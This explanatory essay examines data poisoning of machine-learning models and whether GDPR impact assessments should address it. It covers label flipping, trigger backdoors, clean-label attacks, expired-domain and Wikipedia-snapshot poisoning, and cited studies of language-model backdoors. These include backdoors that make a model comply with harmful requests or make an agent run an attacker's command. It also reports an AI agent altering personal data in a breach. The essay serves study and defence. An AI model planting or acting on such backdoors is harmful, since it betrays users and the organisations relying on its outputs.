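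A business may consider unauthorised modification of personal information as a harm in its risk assessment, and the security auditor also examines protection against it. A company that trains a hiring model on old job applications could therefore deal with poisoning in either review. The security audit has the advantage of requiring an independent person to look at evidence, but an auditor could examine the company's access controls thoroughly without reading any of the applications.

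### Systems outside the high-risk rules

Supporters of the DPIA have a good reply to the argument from the AI Act, because Articles 10 and 15 bind only high-risk systems. The Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on its customers' payments, and a dishonest employee marks 500 stolen-card payments as genuine. The model may then let similar thefts through or block honest customers. Article 15(5) will probably not apply to this model even after December 2027. The bank would probably still need a DPIA, because it is monitoring its customers on a large scale and may freeze their accounts as a result. Article 55 of the Act also sets cybersecurity requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but a bank's fraud detector is unlikely to be one.

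The DPIA also applies earlier. A lender that trains a credit model in early 2027 has no duty under Article 15(5) of the AI Act to check for data poisoning, but it already has to comply with the GDPR. If its DPIA leaves that check to an AI Act compliance team that doesn't start work until the end of the year, the model could be making decisions about applicants for months before anyone examines the training data.

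Opponents can answer that the GDPR's security rule, Article 32, applies more widely than the DPIA requirement. It requires appropriate security for all processing of personal data, whether or not the risk is high, including regular testing of security measures where appropriate. The ICO cites this article in its audit toolkit when it warns about incomplete security assessments. So the bank's security staff should consider whether someone could tamper with the payment records, even if nobody writes a DPIA. Article 32 does not mention poisoning, so the staff have to decide what to test. But it also binds a supplier that trains the model on the bank's behalf, whereas only the bank has a duty to carry out a DPIA.

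## How a few corrupted records change a model

Both sides of this dispute make assumptions about how much harm a few bad records can do. Ordinary quality checks, whoever ran them, would probably expose an attacker who had to corrupt a fifth of a hospital's X-rays to change the model's behaviour, but the check has to be much more careful if 50 images are enough. Experiments have produced figures at both ends of that range because the number depends on the attacker's goal and the type of model.

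### The trade between effect and visibility

Suppose a clinic has 98 patients whose daily doses of a drug average 5 mg, and it uses that average as the starting dose for new patients. An attacker adds two invented patients who take 55 mg each. The total rises from 490 mg to 600 mg over 100 records, so the average becomes 6.0 mg and every new patient starts on 20 per cent too much. But a pharmacist who sorts the column by dose will see two values at eleven times the old average. Two invented records with a plausible dose of 10 mg may escape notice, but they raise the average only to 5.1 mg. To reach 6.0 mg with 10 mg records, the attacker would need 25 of them, about a fifth of the enlarged file.

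The shift in the average equals the poisoned share of the records multiplied by the distance between the false dose and the true average. For the two cases above, that is 0.02 × 50 = 1 mg and 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 mg. In a hospital group with 9,998 patients, the two 55 mg records would raise the average by only 0.01 mg, and the attacker would need just over 200 such records to raise it by 1 mg. For a given false dose, the damage to an average depends on the poisoned share, so a large archive gives protection against a few false records. Recent research casts doubt on whether this also holds for models with millions or billions of parameters.

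### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

Researchers describe the strongest possible attack as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The attacker predicts which parameters the learner will arrive at and chooses the records accordingly:

- **Attacker:** choose P from C, with at most k records, so as to maximise A(θ̂).
- **Learner:** set θ̂ to the value of θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

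| Symbol | Meaning | In the dose example |
|---|---|---|
| D | The genuine records | The 98 real patients |
| P | The poisoned records | The two invented patients |
| D ∪ P | The two sets combined | All 100 records |
| k | The most records the attacker can add | 2 |
| C | The records the attacker can submit without attracting attention | Patients on 10 mg or less, if a higher dose would look odd |
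| θ | The model's parameters | Any candidate for the starting dose |
| L(θ; D ∪ P) | The loss, or total error, of those parameters on the combined records | The sum of the squared differences between θ and each recorded dose |
| θ̂ | The parameters that training arrives at | The average, which is the value that makes that sum smallest |
| A(θ̂) | How well the finished model serves the attacker | The starting dose itself, if the attacker wants it high |

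The same formulation covers other aims if A changes. For an attacker who wants to make a model useless, A is the model's error on clean test records. For a backdoor, A is the attack success rate, perhaps minus a penalty for any loss of accuracy that might reveal the attack. If the attacker edits records instead of adding them, P replaces the original records in D.

The attacker's half is hard to solve exactly, because every candidate for P requires training the model again. A common shortcut is to estimate how a small change in the poisoned records would shift the parameters, and then to adjust the records in whichever direction raises A. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a formula for that shift when the loss is smooth and the poisoning rate, ε, is small:

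shift in θ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × g

Here g is the slope of the loss on the poisoned records minus its slope on the genuine records, both measured at the clean model's parameters. H is the curvature of the loss on the genuine records, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The greater the curvature, the less the poisoned records shift the parameters. In the dose example, with squared error averaged over the records, H is 2 and g is −100 for the 55 mg patients, so the formula gives 0.02 × 100 ÷ 2 = 1 mg, as before.

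An attacker needs something close to white-box knowledge to use this formula. Simpler methods need much less.

### How label flipping works

Suppose a clerk at the lender changes "defaulted" to "repaid" on old loan files. During training, the model predicts a high risk of default for these borrowers, so the software counts an error and adjusts the parameters. These adjustments also lower the predicted risk for other applicants with similar incomes and debts. If all the changed files resemble one future applicant, the adjustments add up to lower that applicant's predicted risk, whereas many would cancel out if the clerk flipped labels in both directions at random.

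Models differ in how well they withstand random and targeted false labels. In Khan and Abusaqer's tests on digits, random flips hurt logistic regression much more than a random forest. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, found the opposite when aiming false labels at one record at a time. The experiment used 30 public tables, each cut to at most 3,000 rows. For every target row, Alparslan replaced one to five other rows with exact copies of the target that carried the wrong label. The random forest then almost always misclassified the target, while logistic regression hardly ever did.

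This is probably because a random forest sorts records into small groups, and a copy ends up in the same group as the original. Logistic regression fits one weight per column to the whole table, so five rows out of 2,400 barely change the weights. The two experiments used different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that how well a model tolerates scattered errors is a poor guide to how well it resists a targeted attack.

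### How a backdoor works

A backdoor attacker first chooses a trigger, which for the lender's model could be an unusual entry under "purpose of loan". The attacker then adds the trigger to the files of some borrowers who look risky and labels all of those files "repaid".

Suppose the model gives each applicant a score of w·x + v·t, where a higher score means a safer borrower. Here x is the ordinary entries, such as income, and w is the weights the model gives them. The variable t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and v is the trigger's weight. The ordinary entries in the poisoned files suggest the borrower will default, but the files are labeled as repaid. These files all contain the trigger, so the software can reduce the error by making v large.

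For an ordinary applicant, t is 0, so v·t is 0 whatever the size of v. A model with a backdoor can therefore perform normally on clean test records. The attacker, or an accomplice, later applies for a loan and enters the trigger as the loan's purpose. The large value of v then outweighs a low income.

### How clean-label poisoning works

When someone else assigns the labels, the attacker has to mislead the model with correctly labelled records. Suppose the attacker wants a skin cancer model to classify a malignant mole as harmless whenever a small coloured sticker appears beside it. The attacker submits photographs of harmless moles with the sticker beside them, and the dermatologist correctly labels them harmless. If the model learns to associate the sticker with harmless moles, it may later classify a malignant mole with a sticker beside it as harmless.

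However, the model may learn nothing from the sticker, because it can already recognise a harmless mole by its shape and colour, and the sticker doesn't reduce its error any further. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers solved this problem in 2019 by weakening the natural features of the poisoned images. In the skin cancer example, the attacker would degrade the moles slightly, so that a doctor could still recognise them but the sticker would be a more reliable clue for the model than their shape and colour.

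In another version, which needs no trigger, the attacker alters a photograph of a harmless mole. The changes are almost invisible to a person, but they make the model's internal representation of the photograph resemble its representation of one particular malignant mole. The altered photograph keeps its correct label, "harmless", so training on it makes the model more likely to label the malignant mole harmless too. The attacker usually needs access to a model similar to the hospital's.

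### Early attacks on email, faces and patient records

Some of the earliest experiments used records about people. Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past messages how strongly each word suggests spam. They sent it junk messages full of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter treated those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate email. Controlling 1 per cent of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. A narrower version used words the attacker expected in one particular message, so that the victim never received it. The attacker did not have to falsify any labels, because the junk messages were spam.

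Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors in face recognition systems of the kind that could control entry to a building. They assumed an attacker who knew neither the model nor its training set and could only add a few images. With around 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. They also showed that the trigger could be a physical object, such as glasses worn by an intruder.

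In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski and colleagues applied the two-level method to linear regression, a simple model that predicts a number. Their data included loans and doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause bleeding if the dose is too high and fail to prevent clots if it is too low. They added records at rates from 4 to 20 per cent, with values chosen to make the model's predictions as wrong as possible. At 20 per cent, there is one invented patient for every four real ones, far more than most attackers could add to a hospital's archive.

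The attacks in these three studies required poisoning 1 per cent of messages, about 50 images, and up to a fifth of a table. Jagielski and colleagues wanted to damage predictions for patients in general, while Chen and colleagues needed the model to learn only a single association. None of the studies was designed to test how the effect of a fixed number of poisoned records changes as the training set grows.

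### Medical misinformation in a language model

Language models learn from much larger collections, so even a very low poisoning rate can mean thousands of documents. In a study published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical information to a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government website about patient safety. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the researchers used 2,000 articles to replace 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.001 per cent, with misinformation about vaccines. Harmful content in the model's answers increased by 4.8 per cent.

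*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the model's results on standard language benchmarks did not change. The increase in harmful answers was modest, but it needed no trigger, so any user who asked about vaccines could receive one. The poison was invented medical text, not patient records. It matters for personal data because a hospital might receive a model that already contains such misinformation and adapt it to its own clinical notes.

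The result does not show whether the number of poisoned articles (2,000) or their share of the training data (0.001 per cent) mattered. To separate the two, an experimenter has to keep the number of poisoned documents fixed and change the amount of clean text.

### The case for count

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scaled the amount of clean text in proportion to model size, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The aim was a model that produced gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally.

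The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They considered an increase of 50 a sign of noticeable damage to the text, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

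They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage at which a developer trains an existing model for a particular use. The backdoor made a model that normally refused harmful requests comply with them when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. Fine-tuning is closer to what a hospital would do with its own records, though this experiment used questions and answers, not patient files.

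The formula for the lender's backdoor suggests why clean data might offer so little protection. In the dose example, every genuine patient's record moves the average back towards 5 mg, but a clean document without the trigger has t = 0, so it gives no information about how large v should be. Millions of such documents may leave the backdoor almost unchanged. Another factor, according to Souly and colleagues, is that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

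Their evidence is limited, partly because gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Backdoors from the first training stage did not survive the later training that turns a language model into a usable assistant. The study shows that a small, constant number of documents can plant a simple backdoor, but not whether the backdoor would still work in a finished product.

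### Challenges from 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that a developer's later training did not remove, but their attack needed many more documents. They wanted an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, to run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. With one type of trigger and 0.1 per cent of the training text poisoned, their largest model ran the command on 20 per cent of test prompts, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 0.0005 per cent poisoned, which was still 2,500 documents, the figure was 1.4 per cent.

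This is ten times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed, for a much weaker result. So 250 is not a general threshold, and a more complex behaviour that has to last probably requires more. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data, because every model trained on the same amount of text, so the two fell together. With another type of trigger, at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 per cent in one with 4 billion. Souly and colleagues also found that larger models were no safer.

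When the aim is to make a model worse in general, the poisoning rate appears to matter more. Halder and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether a share ε of the training text was corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

C and a are numbers fitted to the results. If a were 2, as the paper's theory predicts when the loss is smooth, halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. The law implies that a fixed number of bad documents does less general damage in a larger collection, if the model and its training are otherwise similar. Clean text counteracts this kind of poison because it concerns the same words and facts. Larger models were also more sensitive to a given rate,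 so the law does not mean that they are safe.

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They instructed a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

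Their explanation is that the poisoned records alone do not show which feature matters. Every one of them contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, so the model cannot tell which goes with German. Clean lists without the name settle the question. The researchers express this in a simple formula for L, the strength of the backdoor on a scale from 0 to 1:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

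Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q measures how similar the clean records are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a (not the a in the power law) and c represent how hard it is to change the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned records alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean records raises it to 0.76. But with only 100 poisoned records, no amount of clean data can raise L above 0.06.

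The formula therefore supports the view that an attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned records, which was about 500 in the experiment with 100,000 clean lists. The formula also suggests that the type of clean data matters, and the German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions. The poisoning rate still had some influence, because adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again once poisoned records were so rare that a typical training batch contained less than one. Most of these results come from fine-tuning two small language models, so they do not show that a large developer would see the same effect.

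These experiments suggest that the number of poisoned records matters more than their share of the training set for simple backdoors with a distinctive trigger, within the range of sizes tested, while the share matters more for general damage. The number an attacker needs still varies with the behaviour the attacker wants, the model and the clean data.

### Tables of patient and credit records

Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, extends the constant-count result to medicine, concluding from 41 earlier studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of the size of the dataset. In one hypothetical scenario, an insider adds 250 images to a collection of a million, and a radiology model then misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Abtahi ran no new experiment that held the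 number of poisoned samples fixed while a set of patient records grew. The lower figure also does not hold as a general rule, because 100 poisoned documents failed in every model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch.

There is good reason to doubt that the result applies directly to tables. In a large collection of text, an attacker can use a trigger that appears nowhere else. A loan file has a limited number of columns, and a plausible entry will probably also appear in genuine files. If 300 real borrowers gave the same purpose for their loans and many of them defaulted, training on their files would reduce v. A lender with ten times as many files would have about 3,000 such borrowers, so the attacker would also need more poisoned files. The attacker could avoid much of this problem by using a rare combination of entries.

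Alparslan's experiment supports this reasoning for targeted errors. It included two tabular foundation models, which predict the answer for a new row by comparing it with labelled rows supplied with it, without further training. A single false copy of the target reversed 53 per cent of one model's correct predictions and 65 per cent of the other's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Copies with the correct label reversed almost none, so the false label, not the duplication, caused the errors. Most of the few targets that withstood five false copies already had an exact duplicate in the table with the correct label. The number of genuine records that resembled the target seems to have mattered more than the size of the table, though Alparslan did not vary the size systematically. For a patient with a rare disease, a hospital may have very few similar records.

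Backdoor attacks on tabular data have had mixed results. *CatBack* (2025) reports success rates above 80 per cent in most tests on one dataset and similar results on four others, including one of credit card data. Success rose only slightly with the poisoning rate, which suggests that the lowest rate tested was already nearly enough. An earlier insurance study, *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024), found large differences between attacks on models that predict how much a customer will claim on health insurance and attacks on models that detect fraudulent car insurance claims. The attacks on the fraud models were "very ineffective" and needed an unrealistically high number of records.

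Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of records or a fixed share of them matters less to many organisations than to the developer of a large language model. If an attacker needed 250 records, that would be 0.3 per cent of the hospital's 80,000 X-rays and 2.5 per cent of the lender's 10,000 files. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoors worked at 5 per cent, the lowest rate they tested. A targeted error may need only a handful of records, and neither the hospital nor the lender can assume that its other records would cancel them out.

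## How corrupted records get into the training set

A DPIA usually maps the people, systems and suppliers that handle the data. Supporters of checking for poisoning in the DPIA can argue that this map already identifies most of the people who could corrupt a record. Opponents can reply that the map covers only the data movements the organisation intends, and that poisoned records usually arrive through those same movements. Each argument holds for some of the routes by which corrupted records reach the training set.

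### Staff, contributors and labelling contractors

An employee with permission to edit records can corrupt them without breaking into a system. Abtahi lists hospital staff who could poison a training set during their normal work, including radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators, even though they have no access to the model's code or the computers that train it. In one scenario, an insider with access to the image archive makes a pneumonia model miss cases in certain groups of patients, and Abtahi estimates that the hospital would take six to twelve months to notice.

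If the archive logs edits, the log will contain the technician's name and the time of each change, but it will also contain thousands of honest corrections. A label that was false from the start will not appear as a change. The hospital's DPIA would normally list the technicians among the people with access, but privacy teams tend to think of access as the ability to see the images. The map needs to show editing rights separately because poisoning depends on who can change the images.

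Patients who upload photographs, people who apply for loans and customers who leave ratings can all add records without any special access. One person can also open many accounts. The organisation may keep the account name, the time and the internet address, but for a fake account these may not identify the person behind it. This route appears at the start of a DPIA's map, since collection begins with the form. But a DPIA presents the person filling in the form as someone the processing might harm, so the lender's privacy team could describe its application form in detail and never consider that fifty of the applicants might not exist.

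Unlike patients, labelling contractors can choose the labels. A contractor labelling 5,000 of the hospital's X-rays could mark every image that shows a certain feature as healthy. If the labelling software records who assigned each label, the hospital can send a sample of one contractor's images to another and compare their labels. A DPIA should show this route clearly, because the hospital is giving patients' images to another company and the GDPR requires a contract for that. But it may name only the company and leave out the freelancers who do the work.

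Honest contractors offer little protection against clean-label poisoning by someone else, which subtly alters images but keeps their original labels. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 different attacks. They missed over 86 per cent of the clean-label poisoned images.

### Bought and shared datasets

A clinic that sends the hospital 5,000 images may have received some of them from a regional archive, which collected them from smaller practices. Anyone who handled the files could have altered them. The hospital's map will probably show only a single arrow from the clinic. The delivery record proves who sent the images, and an untouched copy shows whether anyone changed them after they arrived, but neither shows whether they were altered earlier. Hospitals that train a model jointly without sharing records,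 and companies that buy a finished model, know even less about the training data.

It can also be hard to tell where the records in a public dataset came from. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that few people download the largest image collections whole. Instead, developers use them as a source for smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.3 billion. If a DPIA names only the smaller collection, the privacy team will have no reason to act on a warning about the larger one.

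### Scraped web pages

Many of these large image collections are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or a name, because storage is expensive and copyright or privacy concerns can discourage maintainers from republishing other people's pictures. Each user then downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years later. If a site's owner has stopped paying for its domain name by then, anyone can buy the name and put a different image at the old address, but the buyer cannot change the caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different images.

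"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Three of them pair photographs of faces with the names of the people shown, mostly celebrities. At 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The table gives the paper's figures for five of the ten datasets, including how much of each an attacker with 1,000 dollars could have controlled.

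| Dataset and year of release | Contents | Number of images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | Named faces | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub (2014) | Named faces | 100,000 | 4.51% | At least 0.61% |
| VGG Face (2015) | Named faces | 2.6 million | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| LAION-400M (2021) | Captioned web images | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
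| COYO-700M (2022) | Captioned web images | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |

The face datasets were the most exposed, largely because they were the oldest and more of their domains had lapsed. New datasets can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images for under 1,000 dollars.

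To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without supplying any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then used their own computers to simulate an attack. Replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025 per cent, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. In another test, the same number of replacements made a filter for explicit content flag a chosen picture more than 90 per cent of the time. If that picture showed a real person, the filter would wrongly mark her as the subject of explicit material.

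After split-view poisoning, the domain's registration record shows a new purchase and the image no longer matches the original. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for this combination and found no sign of an attack. In the first, only one domain with more than ten images fitted the pattern, and its new owner was just showing advertisements. The search of the second, LAION-400M, was weaker because nobody had kept the original images, so the researchers had to compare numerical summaries of them.

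A privacy team could not find this route by mapping data flows. LAION-400M draws on 5.6 million domains, so the data protection impact assessment would at best name the dataset, not each domain. The team could still ask the engineers whether their download software checks that each image is unchanged since the dataset's maintainer saw it.

The second web route exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, the periodic copies of the encyclopedia that developers train on. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false statement that is in an article when it is copied stays in the snapshot even after an editor deletes it from the live page. The snapshot process worked through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could estimate, usually to within about half an hour, when it would reach a given article. About a third of corrections took longer than an hour. They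 calculated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles this way. For the other 35 language editions they studied, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest figure was 25.3 per cent.

These percentages are theoretical, because the researchers made no edits. They expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users to keep a real attacker well below these figures. A single false sentence in the biography of a living person would be much easier to insert, and it would put inaccurate personal data in the training data of every model trained on that snapshot. Wikipedia's public edit history would show the false sentence and its removal, but a developer who has only the snapshot would have to check that history separately. A DPIA that lists "Wikipedia" as a source would not reveal the false sentence.

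### What dataset maintainers have changed

Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. By the 2024 revision of their paper, six of the ten datasets had published hashes, and the researchers had given the most popular download tool an option to check them. None of the six is a face dataset. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. VGG Face had no hashes, and neither did three large datasets released after the researchers first published their warning.

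Checking hashes also shrinks the dataset. The researchers compared a 2018 dataset with what its web addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Site owners had probably just resized or re-saved most of the other 1.8 million, but a strict check would reject them all. A developer who needs as much data as possible therefore has a reason to skip the check.

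For Wikipedia, the proposed remedies were to copy articles in random order or to delay each snapshot by a day so it could include editors' corrections. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that the foundation changed its procedure. In 2026, Han and colleagues still described buying expired domains as a practical attack, though they did not repeat the measurements.

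### User feedback reused for retraining

Developers often improve a model after release by training it on users' corrections and ratings. Abtahi describes two ways hospital staff could abuse this. A staff member could rate a clinical language model's answers so that it gradually comes to favour certain medicines. Abtahi estimates that this would take six to twelve months to detect, because it looks like ordinary differences between doctors. A staff member could also give false feedback to software that schedules operating theatres, so that it learns to favour one provider. Abtahi's estimate for this is three to six months, because it looks like a quirk of the scheduling.

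The system can log who gave each rating. But a rating is an opinion, so unlike an X-ray label, it often has no correct value to compare it with.

This is the route a DPIA is most likely to miss entirely. The hospital writes the first version before the model has any users, so its map of the data flows ends with a doctor reading the model's output. If the engineers later start to retrain the model on doctors' corrections, data also flow from its use back into the training set. The hospital should then review the DPIA, but that will happen only if somebody tells the privacy team, and the engineers may see the change as one more software update. This is the best example for opponents of relying on the DPIA. Supporters can answer that the privacy team could ask at the outset whether anyone plans to reuse feedback, and make approval conditional on being told if that changes.

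### People who poison data about themselves

Some people alter their own data to stop others from using it. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) presented a free tool for people who want to post photographs online without helping strangers build a face recognition system. Companies such as Clearview AI had collected billions of online photographs for that purpose without asking the people in them.

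Fawkes makes small changes to a photograph, called a cloak, before the owner posts it. This is clean-label poisoning by the same method as the altered mole photographs. The tool looks for a change δ to the owner's photograph x that makes a model represent it much like a stranger's photograph t:

minimise the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(t), while keeping the visible size of δ below a limit ρ

A face recognition model represents each photograph as a list of numbers. If a company trains its model on photographs that their owner has cloaked, meaning altered to mislead such models, the model learns to associate the wrong numbers with her name. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of her, the model matches it to somebody else.

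Shan and colleagues reported that cloaking prevented recognition at least 95 per cent of the time, and every time in tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They acknowledged that this protection depended on people cloaking most of the pictures of themselves, which is difficult when friends and employers also post them.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that such protection cannot last. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the person who posted it can no longer change that copy, but the company can keep it and use it to train a better model when one becomes available. The cloak therefore has to fool every future model for as long as the person's face stays recognisable.

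The researchers tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities, repeating each experiment with 20 different people as the protected user. The tools worked fairly well against an ordinary model, which misidentified protected people 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for everyone else. The researchers then ran other people's photographs through the tools and trained a model on both the plain and the cloaked versions. This model recognised protected people as well as it recognised everyone else. A separate detector found 99.8 per cent of cloaked photographs, with hardly any false alarms.

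A company could also wait for newer recognition models. The version of Fawkes from April 2021 completely defeated the model it was designed against but failed against MagFace, published a month earlier. LowKey did better, but failed against a model that the researchers built from OpenAI's image model CLIP. Updating the tool did not help people who had already posted photographs cloaked with the old version. When half of a person's pictures had the old cloak and half the new, the error rate was only 6 per cent. A single uncloaked photograph could also undo much of the protection, and most people had posted some before these tools existed.

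The experiments used tidy, pre-cropped celebrity photographs, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. But the argument about timing does not depend on the photographs, and other researchers working on the same problem accepted it. A later revision of *Ulixes* (2020) cites the finding as a reason to look for ways to protect photographs without data poisoning. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need legislation more than software.

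In this case the poisoner is one of the people the DPIA is supposed to protect. A company that scrapes faces could list cloaked photographs in its DPIA as a threat to data integrity and propose the detector as a safeguard, but that would reverse the assessment's purpose. The controller is supposed to seek data subjects' views where appropriate, and a person who alters her photographs to defeat face recognition fairly clearly objects to it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that the detector also creates a risk, because the police might single out people who had tried to hide. If the company removed only the cloaked pictures and trained on the person's older, unaltered ones, the check for poisoning would make her easier to recognise.

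Poisoning data as a form of resistance can also harm other people. Artists use a tool called Nightshade to make their pictures harder for AI systems to learn from. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online campaign to feed models false information. It warns that models in hospitals and banks may be easier to damage than the big chatbots because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A patient who objected to a hospital's skin cancer model and submitted altered photographs could put other patients at risk, so the DPIA should offer her a way to refuse without sabotaging the model.

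### Documented incidents

A brief search of news coverage found no confirmed case in which someone poisoned a training set of personal data. The attacks by Carlini and colleagues were measurements and simulations. Abtahi calls the hospital scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents", and the research does not claim that health care is under attack, according to Karolinska Institutet's interview with Abtahi, *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026). People have used Fawkes, which had 500,000 downloads by April 2021, but that does not show that users' photographs corrupted any company's model.

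The closest case involves altered personal data, though no one has reported that the data reached a training set. In September 2026 the Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, announced that it had received its first notification of a breach carried out by an AI agent. According to Infobae's *Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado por un agente* (2026), the agent logged in to an organisation's system, found a weakness in the application, changed personal data and gained access to invoices. This account comes from the organisation, and AEPD had not yet analysed it. If the altered records had later been added to a training set, they would have poisoned it, whether or not the attacker intended that. AEPD's deputy director said that organisations should explicitly include AI-assisted attacks in their risk analyses, because a general reference to malware or unauthorised access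 is no longer enough.

A real campaign has also targeted language models, though not personal data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. In follow-up research, popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. The chatbots may have found those pages in a live search, so the citations do not prove that the campaign changed what any model learned.

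The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because a hospital that found a planted label would probably take it for an honest mistake and correct it without asking who was responsible. The privacy team also has no record of past attacks from which to estimate likelihood, so it can base its score only on how many people could change the records and how easily the hospital would notice a change.

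## Whether poisoning exposes the people in the data

Someone who adds false records to a training set can sometimes make the finished model reveal true ones. Since 2021, researchers have shown that one attack can be both a poisoning attack and a privacy attack. This weakens an argument available to opponents of using the DPIA, which is that NIST lists the two separately. If a poisoned model reveals that a particular patient was in the hospital's files, or completes a sentence with another customer's card number, poisoning threatens confidentiality, the risk that a privacy assessment most obviously has to cover.

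### Membership inference and its error rates

The simplest thing a model can leak is whether someone's record was in its training set. For the hospital's chest X-rays this would reveal little, because thousands of people have had one. But if the hospital had trained a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who could show that a man's record was in the set would know his diagnosis. Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the set, usually relies on the model's confidence. Training reduces the error on the records in the set, so the model tends to be slightly more confident about them than about similar records outside it.

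Researchers judge such an attack by its true-positive rate, which is the share of people in the training set whom it flags as members, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of people outside the set whom it flags. Suppose an insurer wants to know which of its applicants were in the HIV training set, and 100 of every 10,000 were. An attack with a true-positive rate of 50 per cent and a false-positive rate of 24 per cent would flag 50 of those 100, but also 2,376 of the other 9,900. Only about 2 per cent of the people it flagged would have been in the set. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 per cent, it would flag the same 50 and about five others, and 91 per cent of its flags would be right. For this reason, researchers often report the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent.

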